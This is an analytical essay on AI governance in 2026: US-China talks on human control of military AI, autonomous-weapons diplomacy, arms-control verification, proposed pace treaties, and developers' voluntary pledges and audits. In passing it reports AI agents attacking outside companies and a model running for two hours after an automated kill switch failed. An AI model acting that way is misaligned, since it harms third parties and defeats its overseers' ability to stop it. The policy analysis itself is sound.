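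Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

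The alert channel is meant more for accidents and attacks than for broken promises. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down an American hospital by mistake, Beijing could explain before Washington took it for an act of war. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which to pass on. By mid-November the two governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

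Calls between the two governments also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow, VOA reports. Trump's position supports this view, since he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would probably include a treaty with inspectors.

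### Talks among many states

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, diplomats in Geneva were seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. They met at the five-yearly review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. An expert group had drafted elements for an agreement. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

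The convention's member states agreed to two more years of work on autonomous weapons but did not promise a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly resolution. But the convention decides by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States will therefore "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (News, 2026, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*).

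Løvold blames Washington as well as Moscow in the headline. If that is fair, the United States resisted a legal rule on autonomous weapons within two days of its president endorsing human control in Shenzhen. A government can accept a principle while refusing to let a treaty define it, so the two positions are compatible, but they suggest that the principle is easy to accept because it is undefined.

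The outcome in Geneva is also an argument for a bilateral deal, because Russia can't veto an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But if Russia refuses to limit its own autonomous weapons, the United States and China would have to decide whether to limit theirs anyway.

### When proof is dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), examines why rivals spend so much on weapons when both could save money by agreeing to have fewer. It argues that the monitoring that reassures one side that the other is complying also shows it how to attack. An agreement needs enough openness to show compliance but not so much that it leaves a state vulnerable, and often no level of openness meets both conditions.

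A country's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of bad faith, because even a country that never meant to cheat may refuse if inspections would reveal too much that an enemy could use. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 points more to each country than an arms race, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering it. If each inspection adds 10 percentage points to that chance, five are enough. If what each inspection reveals makes the agreement worth 0.4 points less to the host, five inspections subtract 2 points and the agreement is still worth having. If each subtracts 0.8 points, the five subtract 4 and the host refuses.

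Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq is the clearest example, because inspectors who could prove that it had disarmed would also have learned about the sites and security forces of a government that Washington wanted to remove.

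Their theory explains why states that want limits fail to get them. It explains less about a state that would rather race because it expects to win, and American officials often talk as if the United States were such a state. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. If a preference for racing keeps Washington from an agreement, better inspection methods won't help much until that preference changes.

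The risk of opening a data centre to foreign inspectors depends on what they want to know. Satellites already show the largest sites, so a host gives away little by letting inspectors count the chips inside. Checking whether those chips are training a forbidden model reveals more, because inspectors have to learn what is running on them. Data centre owners may also work for the armed forces. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre might be near military computers. Inspectors who study the power supply and cooling also learn how to sabotage them.

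The United States would worry that inspectors might take home methods that help China catch up, while China would worry about showing the United States how few advanced chips it has and where it keeps them.

Human control is even harder to verify in military use. To prove that a person approves every strike, an army would have to show how its command software works, what the operator sees and how long a decision takes. An enemy could use this information to overload or deceive the operators. Sealed recordings that inspectors open only months later would reduce the danger, but an army can't wait months to learn that its opponent has stopped using operators.

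*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) generalises the argument. It compares modern weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see reveals more about the rest of the economy and the armed forces when the technology is widespread. Arms control is hardest when both are true, as they are for AI software. Large clusters of AI chips are a better candidate because they are at least easy to recognise.

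### What three treaties counted

The record of earlier treaties fits this account better than it fits a simple rule that fewer parties are better.

| | START treaties | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1991, 1993 and 2010 | 1972 | 1987 |
| Parties | Two, though the first treaty had five after the Soviet Union broke up | Nearly 190 | 198 |
| What they count | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Nothing | Tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals made, imported and exported |
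| How they check | Satellites, exchanges of data, inspections | No inspections | National reports, and measurements of the air |
| Outcome | Deep cuts, until the last treaty expired in February 2026 | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme | Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals |

The first START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each under its counting rules. New START, the last of these treaties, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it while a cover hid their design. They learned the number they needed and almost nothing else, which is how an agreement avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

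The arrangement didn't last, even though it had only two parties and good counting rules. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The United States knew about this breach immediately but couldn't get the inspections restarted.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans holding germs and toxins for hostile purposes but permits it for medicine and defence, so inspectors can't check compliance by counting stocks. States spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence programmes. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts both objections.

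The Montreal Protocol shows that a very large group can succeed. A handful of chemical companies made most of the ozone-depleting substances it covers, and they could soon sell substitutes. Parties may not trade in these substances with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a strong reason to join, and a fund pays the costs of poorer members. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11. Other researchers traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell, and a secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

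A promise to keep humans in control resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors would have nothing to count. A cap on training is closer to START, because inspectors could count chips as they once counted missiles.

### Two designs for a limit on AI

The most developed proposals are pace agreements, and nobody has published a plan as detailed for verifying the Shenzhen promise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how such a limit should end.

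| | Shenzhen understanding | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The NATO countries and China |
| What it limits | Major military operations without human involvement | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Computing power used to train a model |
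| How states check it | No method announced | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence | Methods taken from other proposals |
| How it ends | No end announced | When experts agree that alignment methods work, perhaps after decades | In steps, under conditions that a new body sets after a fixed period |

Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require states to approve and monitor any smaller run above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council, and each could use its own intelligence services as well as shared inspectors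 to check compliance.

Those outside the treaty would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the plan has no political support today. They include a staged version that builds up to the full treaty, which seems the only realistic way to begin. Washington and Beijing could count chips at a few declared sites long before either let the other examine what the chips were doing.

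Finke is more pessimistic about enforcement and assumes that a violator loses little except its reputation. If so, states will stay in an agreement only if it gives them enough freedom, so the terms for leaving matter a great deal. He reviews eight earlier agreements, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that none has terms for ending the agreement once it has succeeded. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may withdraw.

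A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge safety better, but governments may not accept its verdict on a matter of national survival. Finke therefore combines the two, with the cap holding for a fixed period while a new organisation works out what evidence would justify raising it. Countries might accept such a body more readily if it answered narrow technical questions and left the overall decision to them.

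He would also let a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the signatories notice a rival's construction on the first day and give notice at once, they can resume as the new centre opens, but noticing two months late would give the rival a two-month start. Four months is short compared with other treaties (72% of the 86 agreements in one dataset require at least as much notice), but it would be too long if data centres were built faster.

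Like other pace agreements, both designs leave existing models in use, so the United States and China would need a separate agreement to keep people in charge of military decisions.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an alternative to a signed agreement. They expect states to deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and eventually with strikes on data centres. Each country would monitor the other by spying, so neither would have to admit inspectors. But the threat would be a poor way to enforce human review, since hardly anyone would believe that China would attack a data centre because American officials were approving documents without reading them.

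### Are two powers few enough?

With only two parties, a breach is easier to trace and punish, and each country already has large intelligence services watching the other. Scher and colleagues also expect the two could bring nearly every other country into an agreement, or suppress the rest, if both were frightened enough of superintelligence.

The worse it would be to lose, the more the two countries need to trust each other. In Gan's example, the outcome is worth 2.5 to a country if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances undetected. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, a country that means to keep its word should prefer a pause if it thinks there is at least a 21% chance that the other will do the same. If it regards being overtaken as a national disaster, worth −3 instead of 0.6, it needs to be 73% sure. Having few parties to the agreement does not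 lower that figure, but inspections can raise a country's confidence that the other will pause.

Washington and Beijing have little history of arms control to build on. The United States and Russia had decades of practice in counting each other's missiles, whereas China has never accepted a negotiated limit on its nuclear forces. It refused to join American-Russian talks in 2020, partly because its arsenal was much smaller, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control consultations because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A country with fewer missiles or chips has more to lose by revealing where they are. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Such competition makes China less likely to open its data centres to Americans, though Bessent says it doesn't affect the promise on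 military AI.

Third states are a later danger, at least to an agreement on the pace of AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, whereas if both countries paused, others would take a couple of years. Mistrust between the two could end a joint pause long before then. But a pause meant to last for decades would need other states to join, because a government in Europe or the Gulf could take in researchers and investors whom the two powers had stopped, provided it could get chips.

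The parties could follow the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. If they sold advanced chips and chip-making machines only to countries that accepted the limit, most countries would gain more by joining than by hosting a breakaway project. But smuggling, and algorithms that need fewer chips, would slowly weaken the rule.

Any promise between Trump and Xi about autonomous weapons would be affected by other countries from the start, because a Russian drone that attacks without waiting for an operator may beat an American or Chinese one that has to wait. The United States and China could limit their promise to conflicts between themselves, but if their armies develop autonomous weapons for use against others, they will also have them in a war with each other. The nuclear promise is less fragile, because a country that keeps people in charge of its missiles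 is usually safer from an accidental war even if others do not. The exception is a country that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union feared this and built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to make sure it could still retaliate.

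## What have developers' promises of restraint achieved so far?

In 2026 the leading American developers promised to let outsiders check their safety work, and Anthropic and OpenAI began to do so. The developers did not agree with one another to slow down, though individual companies paused, mostly to fix their own safety problems. Hardly any of the year's promises require a person to review what an AI system does.

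| When | Step | What it limits | Does it depend on rivals? | Who can check it | Result by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy | Pace | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do |
| June | Anthropic calls for a global pause mechanism | Pace | Yes | Nobody yet | No mechanism exists |
| July | Employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Pace | Yes | Nobody yet | It binds no company |
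| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Pace, for a few weeks | No | Each company itself | OpenAI resumed the same month |
| September | Amodei proposes evaluators and a joint limit | Pace | Only the joint limit | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators are at work, but there is no joint limit |
| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Neither pace nor delegation | No | Each company's auditor | Auditors are due by the end of the year |
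| November | Ten companies sign the "Paris call" | Systems that go wrong | No | Unclear | Google and Meta have not signed |
| November | Anthropic delays its next training run | Pace | No | METR, in principle | Too early to judge |

### Promises that wait for a rival

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as the company's models reach set levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Anthropic once promised in the policy to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

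A developer rarely has such a lead. In June, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points on Epoch AI's index, and the median leading model stayed in front for about seven weeks. So a company that will pause only when it is well ahead has promised very little. But the old promise may not have been worth much more, since a company that would lose its market by stopping alone has a strong reason to break its word.

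In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It has also said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did.

A developer that promises to slow down only if others do doesn't have to act until another developer slows down. If OpenAI and Anthropic both made this promise, they could both keep racing indefinitely without breaking it. To prevent that, they would also need to define slowing down, set a common starting date and choose someone they both trust to check. With these terms, a conditional promise would be easier to keep than an unconditional one, because neither company would have to slow down alone.

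Amodei's position changed quickly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government regulate frontier models like aircraft. Outsiders would test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, and the government could block a release. He thought stricter measures might become necessary later. By September he was calling for slower progress. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but believes an extra year or two would be very useful now.

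The July letter from employees of AI companies had more than 1,200 signatures when Axios reported on it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. But employees can't commit their employers, and the letter asks Washington to act. It is evidence that many people inside the companies want an agreement, but weaker evidence that the companies would keep one.

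### Pausing to fix a problem and pausing as part of a bargain

After OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had caused similar but less severe incidents, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September and cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

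None of these pauses depended on what a rival did. A company whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reason to stop even if every competitor carries on, and it starts again when it thinks it has solved the problem. Under an agreement, a company would rather continue but stops because the others do, and it resumes if one of them cheats. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that developers respond to dangers they have seen in their own systems, but not whether the same companies could keep an agreement.

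Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks self-interest is enough to make laboratories move at a safe pace. According to Fladgate, he argues that they already have strong natural incentives to do so. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's own delay as an example.

The pauses support him up to a point, but a company has an incentive to prevent only the damage it expects to suffer itself. In Gan's illustrative example, three racing laboratories hold back for their own sake, using less computing power for capability research than they could, but the probability of catastrophe is still 75%, compared with 6% under a common rule. If he starts from 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%.

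### What rivals accepted in September

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first step, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even full agreement might have let every training run continue.

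Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay. Altman's concrete promise was to match the evaluators. Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release, Fladgate reports, but also said that research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India.

Withholding a model can protect the public from misuse without slowing development, because the developer can still use the model to build the next one. It also means that rivals learn later how far the developer has got. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, so Musk's version of pacing could weaken a pace agreement unless evaluators could see the unreleased models.

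In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to industry self-regulation and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint limit tends to keep developers in the order they were in when it began, so the leader has the least to lose. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the terms, but it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

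Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to back a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". No joint limit followed. In November Amodei included pacing in his principles for a future law but called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He did say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

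### What the White House accord asks for

OpenAI's cancelled release prompted Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to call the heads of the AI laboratories to a meeting, Fladgate reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, with signatures from leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Gan lists the four layers of protection that each company should have:

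1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says the 308-word accord contains no deadlines or consequences. Dates for the auditors and board committees came later. The commentary also says that every frontier laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the signatories agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded.

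That may overstate the case, since Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had demanded very little. According to 李's Chinese news report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the two men had publicly opposed a plan for a joint public-private regulator. Both still signed the accord, so it covers the main chip designer and all five American companies among the nine frontier developers, but not the four Chinese ones.

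Companies were more willing to join when a promise cost them less. Six accepted audits, two promised evaluators employee-like access, and one delayed training.

### Why audits may not slow a race

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it leaves each laboratory free to choose how much computing power it spends on capability research. An audit doesn't change what a laboratory gains by winning the race. In his model, a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold either. Once laboratories had slowed to the pace a common rule would set, another month of delay would reduce the danger by far less than a racing laboratory would require to accept that delay, so every laboratory would want to speed up again.

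Audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories do more safety work. Gan calculates what happens if all three laboratories use a larger share of their computing power for safety.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research while racing | Probability of catastrophe while racing | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
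| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The laboratories respond to the extra safety work by racing faster, because another month of delay now removes less danger. The same happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% gain in productivity would cut the probability from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

Audits do better in these results than Gan concludes. Raising safety work from 5% to 25% at all three laboratories reduces the risk slightly more than nearly stopping capability research at one, which lowers it to 57%. But the accord doesn't require this increase, and 25% would be a drastic change for a company like Anthropic, which reported using 6% of its research computing power for safety.

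The model also omits that an audit could slow a developer by finding a dangerous flaw, which would give the company a reason to pause for its own safety, perhaps before its agents attack anyone. The pause would last only until the company had fixed the flaw, and its rivals would have no duty to wait. Gan acknowledges that his model does not cover how well the monitoring works.

### Are audits a necessary first stage?

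Amodei defends starting with inspection. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, and that this will work better if evaluators can verify the standards. He also calls evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. A developer would be foolish to accept a limit that it can't check, and inspectors need months to learn a company's records and habits. If inspectors begin now, a later limit could take effect much sooner.

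Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that they would constrain developers much. He can't see how to set requirements for risk reports that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, and he notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

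The case for a first stage is sound, but it depends on what the auditors measure and who sees the results. A pace agreement would require them to record how much computing power goes to capability research, and an oversight agreement would require them to test whether reviewers catch errors. The accord requires neither, and Gan points out that it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. So an auditor could do excellent work at Google without giving OpenAI any more reason to hold back.

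A joint standards body could fill part of this gap. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The name and timing come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology publication.

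The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify auditors. 李 adds that it would specify how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. That could make vague promises specific enough for rivals to compare. The reported tasks do not include limiting the pace of development or setting a minimum level of human review.

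The three developers took FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, as their model. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The developers had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Without federal oversight, a company that disliked a ruling could probably leave.

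Membership is another weakness. 李 reports that the working group doesn't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though the standards could cover them once their models are capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will exclude such developers from writing the rules. The group has also considered METR's founder, among others, as scientific adviser. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so she could end up helping to set standards for her own organisation.

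### Did anyone slow down?

Developers kept releasing products through the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, according to Reuters. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after it signed the accord, though 9to5Google reports that few customers could use it at first. Moonshot and Alibaba, which had signed neither the accord nor Amodei's proposal, released new flagship models by November. OpenAI's cancelled release was the clearest exception.

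Releases are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI, because it can hold back a product and keep working. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That gives no sign of a slowdown, though the data ended only about six weeks after Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is a better test. Amodei describes the steps Anthropic took that month as voluntary and unilateral, so the company wasn't waiting for OpenAI or Google. With Gan's value for a head start, a six-week delay raises the odds that an equally advanced rival wins by about 11%. The delay would also do little for safety if rivals used the time to get ahead.

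Despite these promises, the companies moved toward less human review. In August, while it was pausing some training for safety reasons, Anthropic made automatic checks the default on several Claude Code plans. Claude was also leading a growing share of the company's AI research. The automatic checks may well be safer than tired human reviewers, but the change shows how far a company can reduce human approval without breaking any of the year's promises.

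The promise closest to human control came in November, in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. France, Canada and four other countries signed too. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

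Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The ability to shut a system down matters, but a promise to do so helps only when somebody notices that the system has gone wrong. A company could keep that promise and still let AI make every routine decision without review.
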